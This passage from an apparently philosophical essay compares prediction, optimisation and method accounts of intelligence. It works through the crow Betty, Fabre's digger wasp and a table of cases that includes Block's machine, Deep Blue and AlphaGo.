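On the optimisation account, none of this changes Betty's score for getting the food. On the method account, it matters a great deal whether bending was new to her. Even if she already had the routine, it may not have been entirely inborn, because crows also learn from one another. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* describes captive adults that were skilled with sticks but didn't make the species' more complex leaf tools when people gave them the leaves. Young wild crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to make these tools well. On the method account, these young crows would get credit for learning, but less than the crow that first cut such a tool. On the prediction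 account, it matters whether Betty foresaw that a hook would lift the bucket, and her success alone doesn't show whether she did.

### The digger wasp

For decades writers used a digger wasp, *Sphex*, as an example of an inflexible animal. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported this in 1879, moved the cricket forty times, with the same result each time. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous as a warning that clever behaviour can come from a mindless routine.

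Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiments from Fabre up to 1985 and found that their results didn't support such a clear conclusion. In another colony, Fabre found wasps that stopped checking the burrow after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. The repeated check may not be stupid, since another insect could have entered the burrow in the meantime.

So people underestimated the wasp and may have overestimated the crow, in both cases because they knew too little about what the species normally does. They couldn't tell from one success or failure whether the animal would behave differently when the situation called for it. To apply James's test of whether Romeo will find another way round the wall, someone has to put an obstacle in the animal's way.

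### Verdicts on output and verdicts on process

| Case | Common judgement | Prediction account | Optimisation account | Method account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's machine | no intelligence | excellent, unless size counts | excellent, unless efficiency counts | none |
| Deutsch's oracle | a useful instrument | perfect | none without a goal | none |
| Deep Blue | impressive but mechanical | good at judging positions | powerful but narrow | none |
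| Chess network without explicit search | disputed | good at predicting Stockfish's estimates | strong but narrow | none after training |
| AlphaGo's move 37 | creative | unlikely as a human move, but a good forecast of what would win | powerful but narrow | an answer others could learn from |
| Natural selection | brilliant results, no intelligence | bets that improve with experience | powerful and broad but very wasteful | some, if it learns how to vary |
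| Betty | once a clear case, now disputed | depends on whether she foresaw the hook's use | successful at this task | depends on whether bending was new to her |
| Digger wasp | once a mere automaton, now disputed | little evidence | reliable at one task | little evidence |

The oracle's perfect score depends only on its output. Under the optimisation account, the verdicts on the chess engine and the crow likewise depend only on whether the engine wins and whether the crow gets the food. We can reach all these verdicts without knowing how the system works inside or how it came about. The same is true of Block's machine, unless we consider the size of its table.

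Efficiency depends on how a system produces its output. Counting it lowers the scores of Block's machine and natural selection, and can change how the chess engines rank. Judgements under the method account also depend on a system's history. We need to know what Betty had done before to decide whether she found a method, and what a chess program learned and what its programmers gave it to judge the program.

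Knowing what is inside a system is no substitute for knowing its history, or vice versa. Anyone who looked inside Block's machine would find a table, whether programmers or an accident filled it in. But nobody could tell from a finished chess network's weights alone whether it learned to copy Stockfish's estimates or discovered equally good ones through self-play, and under the method account the discovery deserves much more credit.
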